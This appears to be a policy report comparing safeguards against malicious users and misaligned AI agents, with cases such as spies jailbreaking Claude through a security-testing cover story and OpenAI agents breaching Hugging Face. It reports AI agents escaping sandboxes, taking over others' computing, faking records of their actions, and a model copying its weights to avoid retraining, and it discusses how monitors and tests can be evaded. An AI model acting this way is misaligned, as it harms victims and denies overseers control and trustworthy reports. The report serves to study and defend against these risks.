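| Recovery from errors | People had to check Claude's results for false claims | Agents reproduced one another's findings and worked around failures |
| Resource acquisition | People supplied the accounts, and Claude collected credentials inside the targets | Agents found credentials online and took over a computing environment rented by a Modal customer |
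| Replication | None reported | None reported; OpenAI had launched the agents itself |
| Concealment | People disguised the attack as security testing | Agents faked some records of their own actions |

The two cases overlap most in planning and tool use, which supports the idea that the same technical skill can serve an attacker or a misaligned model. In the other rows, people often did for Claude what OpenAI's agents did for themselves, so the spies could do real damage with a weaker and less reliable agent. Two cases cannot establish how much autonomy makes each risk serious, but these fit the view that misuse becomes serious at a lower level of autonomy than harm by a model acting alone.

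OpenAI first judged a model to have reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest threshold that might have warned of the breach, in September, two months after the breach happened. Part of the explanation may be that the agents worked as a group. METR judged that together they reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A test that scores one agent working alone would underestimate what 700 of them can do together.

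### Four types of rogue activity

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) divides rogue activity into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. As of October 2026, Sourbut thinks the first two have happened and the other two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system. Claude did this for the spies, and OpenAI's agents did it to Hugging Face, so it is common to both misuse and loss of control. Breaking out means escaping the environment a model is supposed to stay in. OpenAI's agents had to do this before they could attack anyone outside the company, but the spies' agent didn't, because its operators had connected it to the tools and networks it needed.

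A full escape would put the model itself beyond its developer's control, for instance by moving its weights to outside computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran commands on other companies' machines, but the model directing those commands stayed at OpenAI. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish. The attack lost its main coordinators and died down. A copy of the model running outside OpenAI would not have stopped with them.

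In insider infiltration, an AI system would work against an organisation from a trusted position inside it. OpenAI's agents came close in one respect by gaining administrator access to a research cluster, but they had to break in to get it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations using AI in high-stakes settings, such as government agencies with classified information, treat the models as possible insider threats.

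### Where people could intervene

In the espionage campaign, Anthropic could act against the accounts and the people using them. A better check on whether the operators worked for security firms might have stopped the attack at the start. That check would not have helped OpenAI, where the user was the company itself and the claim to be doing authorised security testing was true. OpenAI had to control what its agents could reach and how they were overseen. It could have denied them access to a shared service with a route to the internet, monitored their reasoning, or stopped the evaluation after the June alert.

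The victims had much the same options in both cases. Hugging Face cut off the agents by revoking credentials, as it would have done with a human intruder. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their access was gone and waited or told the others. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. OpenAI had to stop the agents themselves, and it did not connect them to the breach until 20 July, a week later.

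Some safeguards that companies use against malicious customers might also have helped at OpenAI, because they respond to what a model does regardless of who wants it done. METR thinks the disabled hacking filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software in its public ChatGPT product could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks.

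## Which safeguards work against a malicious user, a misaligned model, or both

Whether a safeguard against malicious users also works against a misaligned model depends mainly on what it checks or restricts. An identity check screens only the user, so it doesn't stop a model that pursues its own goal while working for an honest customer. A limit on what an agent can access works against both malicious users and misaligned models, as long as neither can remove it.

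The extortion agent, which serves a criminal, and the runaway website agent, which works for an honest firm, make useful test cases.

### Google's two processes

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* divides protective measures into security mitigations, which guard the model's weights against theft and tampering, and deployment mitigations, which limit the harm a model can do in use. Google has one process for choosing deployment mitigations against misuse and another for misalignment and automated AI research.

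The misuse process Google describes applies only to external deployment, meaning release to anyone outside the company. Google assembles safeguards, which may include safety training, monitoring, user verification, action against accounts, and detecting and patching jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse). Google then tests the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. The release goes ahead only if the responsible governance body accepts that estimate.

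The steps are the same for misalignment and automated research, but they also apply to "high-risk internal deployments". These are cases where Google employees use the model for work that could enable severe harm, such as building security infrastructure or automating machine-learning research. The suggested safeguards are limits on what the model can do, monitoring with escalation, audits and alignment training, in addition to measures against large-scale misuse.

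Google also judges the remaining risk differently for misuse and misalignment. For misuse, it may consider whether another company's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, since a malicious user could then use that model instead. The misalignment process lists the model's propensities instead of this factor. Leaving it out makes sense, because a badly protected model elsewhere would not reduce the damage a misaligned model could do inside Google.

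Google explains in a footnote that it has two processes because the two dangers can arise in different kinds of deployment. It adds that security mitigations are "generally beneficial to both kinds of risk".

### Refusals and filters

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two kinds of training data. One is sample refusals, which the model learns to imitate. The other is pairs of replies with the harmless one labeled as better, and training on these makes the model more likely to produce harmless replies.

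A refusal would stop the extortion agent at the first instruction if the model recognised the request as criminal. The spies who used Claude got past this safeguard by posing as security testers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that total robustness to jailbreaks may be impossible. It compares jailbreaks to images designed to fool image-recognition software, a problem researchers had not solved after a decade and more than 9,000 papers.

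The website agent's owner asks it only to keep a website online, which is a harmless request that it should accept. Refusal training therefore offers little protection against a misaligned model. However, OpenAI points out that safeguards against misuse can limit a misaligned model's use of another model's abilities. For example, if the website agent sent a second, well-trained model a request for help breaking into a server, the second model might refuse.

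Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. The ones that need the least compute are probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Others are language models trained or instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. When a filter flags something, the company can end the conversation, prompt the model to refuse, or pass the request to a weaker model.

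An input filter would not flag the website owner's request. An output filter could catch either agent, because code for breaking into a server is much the same whether a criminal asked for it or the model wrote it for its own purposes.

The rarity of harmful requests limits how strict a public filter can be. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95 of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. The share of flagged requests that are really harmful is then:

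95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

If the company blocked everything the filter flagged, it would turn away about a hundred harmless requests for each harmful one. It can block fewer harmless requests by having a more capable model review the flagged ones. A company can probably be stricter with its own staff, who can ask a colleague to clear a false alarm. Stricter filtering would help against a misaligned model in internal use, but only if the filters are on there.

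### Identity checks and bans

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that AI companies could vet customers who want access to dangerous abilities, much as banks have to know who their customers are. A company could ask for government identification, check the customer against lists of known terrorists, review their past requests, and require a statement of intended use. It could then compare that statement with how the customer uses the model.

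These checks might stop the extortionist, or at least make the extortionist easier to trace. They would not stop the website agent, because its owner would pass them honestly.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends identity checks at several points in the AI supply chain, including the sale of computing power, to prevent misuse. But an agent that wants to run on rented servers also has to become a customer, so a hosting company that required proof of who ultimately controls an account would obstruct a runaway agent as well as a criminal. Microsoft's proposal covers "frontier-scale" computing, however, so it could miss an agent that rents a few ordinary servers.

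An account ban works against a person only if that person cannot easily return under another name. OpenAI proposes to test this by having a team pose as attackers and count how many accounts it can create without detection. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that AI companies should also penalise attempts to evade their monitoring, as US law does in banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and because some customers split larger sums into smaller ones to avoid the reports, lawmakers made the splitting a crime.

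A ban can also stop a misaligned agent that depends on its owner's account, even if the owner has done nothing wrong. This fails if the agent has its own copy of the weights or has opened accounts the developer does not know about.

### Narrow permissions

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can read, change or spend. If the website agent had been able to edit only one website's files, with no payment account or general internet access, it would have had to get past those limits before it could rent a server.

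Microsoft recommends that every agent have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Controls outside the model should enforce these limits, and the most consequential systems should also have an external "safety brake" that can pause or isolate the agent. External controls matter because a rule that exists only in the agent's instructions fails if the agent doesn't follow it.

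The same limits would do little against the extortionist, who decides what the extortion agent may do. An attacker can set an agent's permissions without stealing the model's weights, as the spies did when they rented access to Claude and connected it to hacking tools themselves. A developer can restrict an outside attacker's agent only in products where the developer supplies the tools and computers, such as an online coding environment.

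Permissions are more useful against malicious people who do not control the agent's surroundings, such as an employee who tries to misuse the company's agent or an outsider who tries to take over a firm's agent by planting instructions in a document it reads. In either case, the agent can do only what its permissions allow. OpenAI calls this kind of takeover "subversion by an adversary" and includes it among the dangers that its safeguards against misaligned models should address.

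After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems so that one compromised service alone would not give an agent access to the internet or to other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. These changes would hinder a human intruder on the same network as well as a misaligned agent.

### Monitoring and code review

Monitoring an agent means reviewing the commands it runs, the tools it uses and, where possible, the reasoning it writes out. A person or another AI system can do this and stop the agent if necessary.

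OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why reviewing one action at a time may not be enough. During limited internal use, a model built to work for long periods took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not revealed, including acting outside its sandbox. Each step could look acceptable even when the sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model, built a monitor that reviews entire sequences of actions, and later restored limited access.

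To evaluate the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour because OpenAI already knew about these failures. Reviewing whole sequences should also help against attackers, since the spies had divided their campaign into small tasks that each looked harmless.

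Monitoring works against both malicious users and misaligned models only if the alert reaches the right person. The monitor that OpenAI described in July can pause a session and alert the user, who may then let the model continue. This works well when the model has departed from an honest user's wishes, but a malicious user would tell it to continue.

The monitoring system OpenAI described in August alerts the company's staff instead. The target is to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If a critical security boundary has probably been breached, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that took one action a second could take 3,600 actions in that hour. That delay might be acceptable if an agent is stealing data slowly, but not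 if it can delete a database in one step.

Reading the model's reasoning is likely to reveal more about misalignment than about misuse. OpenAI's agents sometimes wrote that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised. But a model that believed a criminal's cover story might describe its work as an ordinary security test, so its reasoning would give a monitor little cause for concern.

Monitoring also makes models more expensive to run. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power they need, although the figure varies widely between tasks.

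Code review is a slower kind of oversight that happens before a change takes effect. OpenAI's security rules call for more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure, and for records that let staff undo them. Review can stop a misaligned coding agent or a malicious employee from weakening a safety check. It does not stop an extortionist who writes attack code on private machines, where nobody reviews it.

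Potential victims can also use code review. When agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, the project's maintainers could reject it whether or not a person had ordered the attack. But review becomes less reliable as models improve. OpenAI gives the ability to insert subtle flaws "that survive expert review" as an example of its middle tier for loss of control.

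### OpenAI's five claims

Alignment training tries to change what a model is inclined to do. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* treats it as one of several ways to show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm. A developer has to address every plausible route to harm with at least one of five claims. Some of the claims would also help if the model's principal were malicious:

- Lack of autonomous capability means that the model cannot carry out the harmful task on its own. A criminal may be able to do the parts it cannot.
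- Value alignment means that the model applies human values in new situations, even without instructions, and shows very little sign of deception or scheming. Such a model should also turn down a criminal, if it recognises what the criminal is doing.
- Instruction alignment means that the model understands and follows instructions, including vague ones, and that the instructions rule out severe harm. This helps against a criminal only if somebody else's instructions take priority.
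- Reliable and robust system oversight means that people and AI monitors detect harmful actions and prevent them. It works against a malicious principal who has no authority over the overseers.
- System architecture means that the model lacks the access, or the ability to persist for long enough, that the harm would require. It works against a malicious principal who cannot change the system.

OpenAI has three other claims for safeguards against malicious users: users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, monitoring will catch them before the harm becomes unacceptable, and the people with access will not misuse it. OpenAI says the first two can also help show that safeguards work against a misaligned model. It does not say this about trusted access, presumably because a model can be misaligned even if its users are trustworthy. In September 2026, OpenAI again treated the two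 dangers separately when it described its safeguards for Astra, with one section on "robustness against cyber abuse" and another on alignment and monitoring.

Outside reviewers have criticized the plans for misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misaligned models in internal use but considers the proposed safeguards inadequate. It also objects that OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that they work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed the policies of 12 companies and found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with companies mostly describing open research directions. OpenAI's isolation and monitoring work in the summer of 2026 went beyond describing research directions, but it came after the breach.

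### Obedience and refusal

Instruction alignment reduces the risk from a misaligned model but increases the risk from a malicious user. It would have made the website agent shut down when the firm told it to, but it would also make the extortion agent follow instructions to extort clinics.

Alignment training may also make a model more useful to a malicious user. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. The same improvement would presumably help an extortion agent follow a criminal's plan for weeks.

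*Misalignment or misuse?* argues that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly raise the risk that future general-purpose agents will be catastrophically misused. It accepts that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. To reduce the risk, it recommends making models more robust, using control methods and, above all, good governance.

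Developers can ease the conflict by training a model to give their standing instructions priority over a user's requests, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes. An obedient model would then refuse to help an extortionist because the developer had forbidden such help. OpenAI's definition of instruction alignment seems to rely on something similar, since it requires the instructions themselves to rule out severe harm.

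Models do not always prioritize the right instructions when instructions conflict. OpenAI told the long-running model to post the results of a test only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The test's own instructions said to post them on a public website, and the model got around its sandbox to follow those instead.

Ranking instructions by who gave them also fails if the malicious person ranks highest. Someone who steals the weights can write new standing instructions, and so can an employee with enough authority. A model that refuses because of its own values would be harder to misuse this way, at least until someone retrained it.

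But strong values can make a model harder to correct. In the experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus often copied out its weights when it faced retraining to comply with harmful requests. A developer would want a model to refuse those requests, as a safeguard against misuse, but would fear a misaligned model copying its weights to avoid retraining.

A partial solution is to distinguish declining to act from resisting control. A developer could train a model to refuse harmful orders from anyone, but never to interfere when an authorised person tries to stop or retrain it. The extortion agent would then not start, and the website agent would not run away. This training would not protect against a thief who retrains the model, which is one reason weight security matters so much.

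### Weight security

Most safeguards against misuse depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights. A misaligned model that copied out its own weights would also escape its developer's monitoring and permission limits. Google's framework says that security mitigations protect against both theft and a model exfiltrating itself.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends that developers give access only to people who need it, for only as long as they need it, and watch for unusual activity. It also recommends letting other software use the model only through a narrow, hardened interface. Special hardware can keep the weights encrypted while the model runs, so that someone who broke into the server could not read them, but this makes it harder for engineers to find faults during training.

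Some of these measures protect only against thieves, while others could also stop a model. Google lists background checks on staff under one of its security levels. These can reveal a dishonest employee but don't apply to a model. Sandboxing and round-the-clock incident response could stop either. A model that tries to copy itself also differs from a thief because it already runs on computers that must have access to its weights.

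Google sets its security levels using a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, and acknowledges that RAND did not design the scale specifically for automated research and misalignment. Google explains the level it recommends for models with dangerous hacking skills by considering whether states might want to steal them and how well society could adapt. It does not mention that such a model would also be better at stealing its own weights. A security level high enough to stop the expected thieves could therefore be too low to stop the model.

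Weight security also doesn't prevent harm that can be done without the weights leaving the developer's computers. The spies used Claude as ordinary customers, and the model that attacked Hugging Face stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout.

### Removing the ability

A model that lacks a dangerous ability cannot use it, either for a malicious user or for its own ends. A developer can try to prevent the ability from developing by removing the relevant material from the training data, but classifying all the data is expensive and somewhat inaccurate. In gradient routing, the developer tries to confine the unwanted ability to one part of the network during training, then deletes that part. Unlearning methods are meant to remove the ability from a model that already has it.

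*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes that restoring a suppressed ability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it, which is a demanding standard. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model or only made it harder to access. Suppression that falls short of the standard can still help while the developer controls the weights, because customers cannot freely retrain the model.

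This approach suits specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular pathogen, better than it suits autonomy. A model learns skills such as planning, using tools and recovering from errors from a vast range of ordinary material, and an agent without them would be of little use to customers.

A company could instead offer two versions of a model and give only vetted customers the one with the dangerous ability. This would reduce misuse, but if the more capable version were misaligned, it would still be dangerous to those customers and to the company.

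### Before and after release

Companies build most misuse safeguards for when outsiders get access to a model. Before then, their own researchers often work with a version that lacks these safeguards. OpenAI's testers use a version that almost never refuses requests, to find out how much a determined attacker could get the model to do.

At this stage, developers have to rely almost entirely on permissions, monitoring and security. Google requires deployment mitigations against misalignment for high-risk internal deployment, but not for further development of the model. It defines internal deployment as release to employees for internal use. A test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach might count as development and so fall outside the requirement, although Google says it also applies mitigations during development as appropriate.

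Malicious employees are another danger before release. Google believes that its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, adequately address insider misuse at its current misuse thresholds. Limiting an agent's permissions and monitoring it would add some protection, because both measures apply whether the agent is misaligned or following a malicious employee's orders.

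OpenAI has been extending its safeguards to earlier stages of development. By August 2026, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's long-term aim is for this documentation to become a full safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, assigns sandboxes to research, alignment tests and close monitoring to internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment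 to external deployment.

The law has also begun to cover the stages before release. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage risk, including during internal deployment. OpenAI's framework for complying with such laws covers its released models and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight.

### The safeguards compared

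The table assumes the malicious user is an outsider who rents access to the model. An attacker who has the weights and suitable hardware can ignore the developer's filters, bans, permissions and monitoring, and can retrain the model not to refuse. Removing an ability from the model may still slow that attacker, depending on how hard the ability is to restore.

| Safeguard | Against a malicious outside user | Against a misaligned model | Main weakness |
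|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Helps if the model recognises the harm | Helps little, because nobody makes a harmful request | Cover stories and jailbreaks |
| Input filters | Help | Help little | Harmful work can begin with a harmless request |
| Output filters | Help | Help if they are on during internal use | Testers often need them off |
| User verification | Helps | Helps only when hosting companies and similar services check their own customers | An honest owner can have a misaligned agent |
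| Account bans | Help until the user opens another account | Stop agents that depend on the account | No effect on a model running from copied weights |
| Narrow permissions | Help only where the developer supplies the tools and computers | Help | An agent may find a way past them |
| Monitoring of agent actions | Helps if alerts go to someone other than the user | Helps | Fast actions can do harm before anyone responds |
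| Code review | Helps only where the intended victim reviews the code | Helps | Capable models may write flaws that reviewers miss |
| Alignment training | Good values help, but obedience to the user can make misuse easier | Helps if it works | Developers have difficulty confirming that it has worked |
| Weight security | Prevents theft | Prevents self-exfiltration | No effect on harm done through ordinary access |
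| Removal of the ability | Helps | Helps | Hard to apply to autonomy without making the agent less useful |

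## Whether one threshold can trigger both sets of safeguards

A capability threshold combines a finding about what a model can do with a response to that finding. A company can use one finding for both misuse and loss of control but respond to each differently, or it can use the same response for both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each made a different choice.

### One trigger with one response

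In 2023, OpenAI applied the same rules to all its risk categories, so a high score for autonomy had the same consequences as a high score for hacking or persuasion. It planned to score each model before and after adding mitigations, its term for safeguards. Three rules then applied:

- If a model reached High in any category before mitigations, OpenAI would strengthen its security so that nobody could get around the safeguards by copying the model out.
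- OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or lower after mitigations.
- OpenAI would continue developing a model only if it scored High or lower after mitigations, except for work that made the model safer.

OpenAI (2023) explained that a rise in any one category would be enough, because abilities do not all improve at the same rate.

Under these rules, OpenAI could respond without first deciding who might do the harm. This approach works well for weight security, which can stop both a thief and a model that tries to copy itself. It works less well for release, where OpenAI suggested that giving a High model only to trusted parties might lower its risk to Medium. That would keep the model away from criminals, but a trusted customer could still end up running the runaway website agent.

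The score after mitigations has a similar weakness. In a sample scorecard that OpenAI made up to illustrate the format, a model's autonomy score falls from Medium to Low because the version with safeguards fails to buy server space or complete freelance jobs. Misuse and loss-of-control risk have both fallen if the safeguards removed the ability, but if they only taught the model to refuse, the lower score is mainly evidence about misuse, since a misaligned model could refuse the testers and still rent a server for itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2023 approach to misuse mitigations "deeply confused" and describes the problem as fixed in the 2025 version.

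OpenAI made one exception to the uniform treatment. If a model reached Critical before mitigations, OpenAI also wanted "dependable evidence" that it would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. The website agent would fail this condition, but the extortion agent could pass it because it attacks clinics only on a criminal's orders.

OpenAI required dependable evidence of alignment only at the Critical level, however. A model at the High level for autonomy could already do original machine-learning work on OpenAI's production code, which might be enough to tamper with a successor. OpenAI asked for no evidence about what such a model would start on its own. It also did not explain what would make evidence dependable. In one of its example scenarios, staff forecast that a model will reach Critical for hacking within six months. OpenAI responds by holding back training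 until it has mitigations and by tightening security, but the scenario does not mention evidence of alignment.

### One trigger with several arguments

Anthropic attaches three arguments to its "Automated R&D" threshold. Once a model can replace the company's researchers or has dramatically accelerated AI progress, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong case about each of these groups:

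- **Outside users.** No user or team, even one backed by a powerful state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. This probably requires security at about level 4 on RAND's scale.
- **Insiders.** The model does not significantly help malicious employees cause a catastrophe, even those with the greatest possible access. The developer has to consider internal tools that have fewer restrictions than its public products, and the possibility that someone secretly modifies the model.
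- **The models themselves.** Training has not given the models dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident, or they are unlikely for some other reason to cause a catastrophe on their own.

A developer cannot make up for a weak argument about one group with a strong argument about another. A model that nobody can jailbreak, for example, might still sabotage its successor. But one safeguard can support more than one argument. Anthropic, for instance, plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems.

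The argument about the models will probably be the hardest to make. By the time a model crosses this threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the company's risk assessments, and they may be good at deception. Anthropic therefore recommends very high standards of evidence and careful attention to whether AI systems have manipulated the key results.

Anthropic presents the three arguments as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to meet them if its competitors do not. It plans a more limited set of measures regardless of what competitors do. Besides the logs, it plans to fund ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment, improve its own search for jailbreaks and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

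All three arguments also become necessary at the same, very advanced level. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements. It already has an earlier threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings. The argument for that threshold can be fairly simple at first and rely mainly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer has to add evidence from monitoring, restrictions on access and tests of propensity.

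OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra in 2026. It required protection against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model based on a single finding that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It reported different evidence for each kind of protection. In tests using jailbreaks to get help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

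To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI planted targets in the infrastructure around the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checked whether a model would attack them instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the planted targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement in the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach, but the test closely resembled that incident. The UK AI Security Institute also found Astra more prone than earlier OpenAI models to unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. The refusal rate and the planted-target result could not have substituted for each other.

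### Separate triggers

Google mostly uses separate capability levels for misuse and misalignment, and responds to them differently. A model that reaches a misuse level, for instance by substantially helping with cyberattacks, goes through the process for malicious users. If a model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level, Google periodically assesses the risk from misalignment. If it considers the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

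This lets Google start checking for misalignment early, with less evidence than it would require for a model that could help cause a catastrophe. A critical level concerns severe harm, so the company has to produce a safety case before external release. The stealth level concerns significant but not severe harm, so a risk assessment without a safety case is enough.

The weakness is that a model might be dangerous without reaching any of the levels. Google considers the risk from a model that reaches none of them acceptable for both further development and deployment, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. That is reasonable if Google has thought of every important route to harm. But a moderately skilled, self-sustaining agent could be dangerous without reaching any of the narrower thresholds.

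Google separates misuse from loss of control at some thresholds, but its thresholds for automated machine-learning research trigger safeguards against both. In this respect, its design is close to Anthropic's.

### The case for sharing a trigger

A company that uses one threshold to trigger both sets of safeguards needs only one set of tests. Good autonomy tests can take months to build, and many of the skills they measure matter for both misuse and loss of control, so measuring them twice would be wasteful.

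This is a good argument for using the same test results for both risks, but not necessarily for using the same threshold for safeguards. A company can run one test and set a separate threshold for each risk. It may also need to run parts of the test differently for each.

A shared trigger also avoids gaps when nobody can tell in advance who will cause the harm, because the company prepares for both misuse and loss of control. Examples are the card thief's agent, which ignored an order to stop, and a model that an employee has secretly trained for sabotage. A company with separate triggers has to decide which danger each case belongs to and may prepare for the wrong one.

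A supporter of separate triggers could reply that the gap exists because the categories are too narrow. The company could let a finding about either danger trigger both sets of safeguards whenever the route to harm is unclear. This would close most of the gap, but the triggers would no longer be fully separate.

The remaining advantage of a shared threshold is earlier warning. If criminals can use an agent before it is capable enough to do severe harm alone, a shared threshold set for criminals will also prompt the company to prepare for misaligned models. In 2023, OpenAI pointed out that safeguards such as stronger security take a long time to prepare, and planned to forecast risks for that reason. The spies used Claude in 2025, when the agent still needed people to approve each escalation, ten months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone's approval. However, two incidents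 at different companies are weak evidence that misuse generally becomes dangerous first, and the warning comes early only if it does.

### The case for splitting it

Companies need control measures from the first internal use of a capable agent, which is earlier than they need misuse safeguards. If a shared trigger leads to a single review just before release, the control measures will start only after months of internal use.

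One finding can trigger both sets of safeguards, each with its own deadline. For models with High hacking ability, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires misuse safeguards for external deployment and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. A company can also tie some safeguards to a stage of development instead of waiting for a test score, as OpenAI has proposed for frontier reinforcement learning runs.

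Misuse and loss of control also call for different evidence. Google makes an allowance for stealthy models that are very unlikely to have harmful propensities. This makes sense for misalignment, but good propensities would not help against a criminal who can get the model to obey.

A shared test also creates a single point of failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is dangerous in both ways and that a test has a 10% chance of missing this. If the company relies on that one test, there is a 10% chance that it adds neither set of safeguards. If it has a separate test for each danger, and the errors are independent, the chance that both tests miss is much lower:

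10% × 10% = 1%

But there is now an 18% chance that exactly one test misses and the company adds only one set of safeguards. A company could avoid this by adding both sets if either test gives a warning. It would then have a 1% chance of missing both and no chance of adding only one. It would also get more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, the two together would flag nearly 10%.

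A second test would help less than this, because the two tests' errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that recognises one test and fails on purpose may do the same on the other. A second test helps more if it works differently, for example by checking records of the model's ordinary work for attempts to avoid monitoring.

Finally, a shared trigger can impose safeguards that a model does not need or omit ones that it does. Monitoring takes extra computing power, and OpenAI reports that securing its research environments after the Hugging Face breach caused "great cost and delays". OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt users' legitimate work, including work that does not look related to cybersecurity. A company that spends money on unnecessary safeguards has less for other precautions, and its staff may learn to ignore the alarms.

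Some of this spending is useful anyway. Engineers need practice running a monitoring system, and false alarms from a fairly harmless model can help them adjust it before a more dangerous model arrives. A company's estimate of when misalignment becomes dangerous may also be too late, in which case safeguards that seemed premature will have been on time. The acceptable amount of waste depends on how far apart the two danger levels are.

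### Where to put the line

Suppose a company scores autonomy from 0 to 10 and gives its agents only narrow access to its systems. With its current safeguards, the risk from misuse becomes unacceptable at 4 and the risk from misaligned action at 6.

If the company sets one shared threshold at 4, misuse safeguards start on time and control measures start two points early. If it sets the threshold at 6, control measures start on time, but misuse safeguards are missing from 4 to 6. A threshold at 5 starts misuse safeguards one point late and control measures one point early.

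The cost of each choice depends on how fast models improve. If a new model gains one point every four months, two points take eight months. Suppose the company spends $5 million a month running agents that it would monitor, and monitoring adds 20%. Drawing the line at 4 then costs this much in early monitoring:

$5 million × 20% × 8 months = $8 million

Drawing the line at 6 saves $8 million but gives criminals eight months with an inadequately protected model. If both estimates are right, most people would presumably draw the line at 4, because $8 million is small compared with severe harm.

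Now suppose the company gives the same agents broad internal access, so they can edit training code, approve one another's changes and start large computing jobs. An agent no longer has to break in or find money for servers, so misaligned action becomes an unacceptable risk at 3. Misuse by outsiders still becomes an unacceptable risk at 4, because customers have no more access than before.

| Agents' internal access | Shared line | Misuse safeguards | Control measures |
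|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4 | On time | Two points early |
| Narrow | 6 | Two points late | On time |
| Broad | 4 | On time | One point late |
| Broad | 3 | One point early | On time |

The order has reversed, so loss-of-control safeguards are now needed before misuse safeguards. When the model's access was narrow, a threshold of 4 triggered the loss-of-control safeguards earlier than necessary. Now that access is wider, the same threshold triggers them one point, or four months, too late. The company caused this by changing permissions, so retesting the model would give the same score as before.

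The company could move the shared line to 3, but it might have to move it again whenever it gave agents new tools. It would probably do better to make access a trigger too. For example, it could forbid broad internal access until control measures are in place, whatever the model's score. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings depends partly on access for the same reason.

The company also needs a margin for error. If a test can underestimate a model by one point, and a model can gain another point before the next test, the company needs to set the threshold at 2 for a danger that begins at 4. Google uses "alert thresholds" for this purpose. They are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment, and Google may adjust them if progress becomes too fast for its safety buffer.

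The example does not show that a single score hides which parts of autonomy a model has. Two models might both score 5, one because it plans well but cannot get an account with a hosting company, and the other because it is good at opening accounts but loses track of long tasks. The good planner would probably be more dangerous inside an AI company, while a criminal might prefer either, depending on which steps people could do by hand. A company that uses a shared score would therefore need to keep the results for each part and consider them separately when it chooses safeguards.

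### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed about whether a cybersecurity threshold had triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of releasing it without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

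The Midas Project argued that a High rating for cybersecurity was enough to require the extra safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

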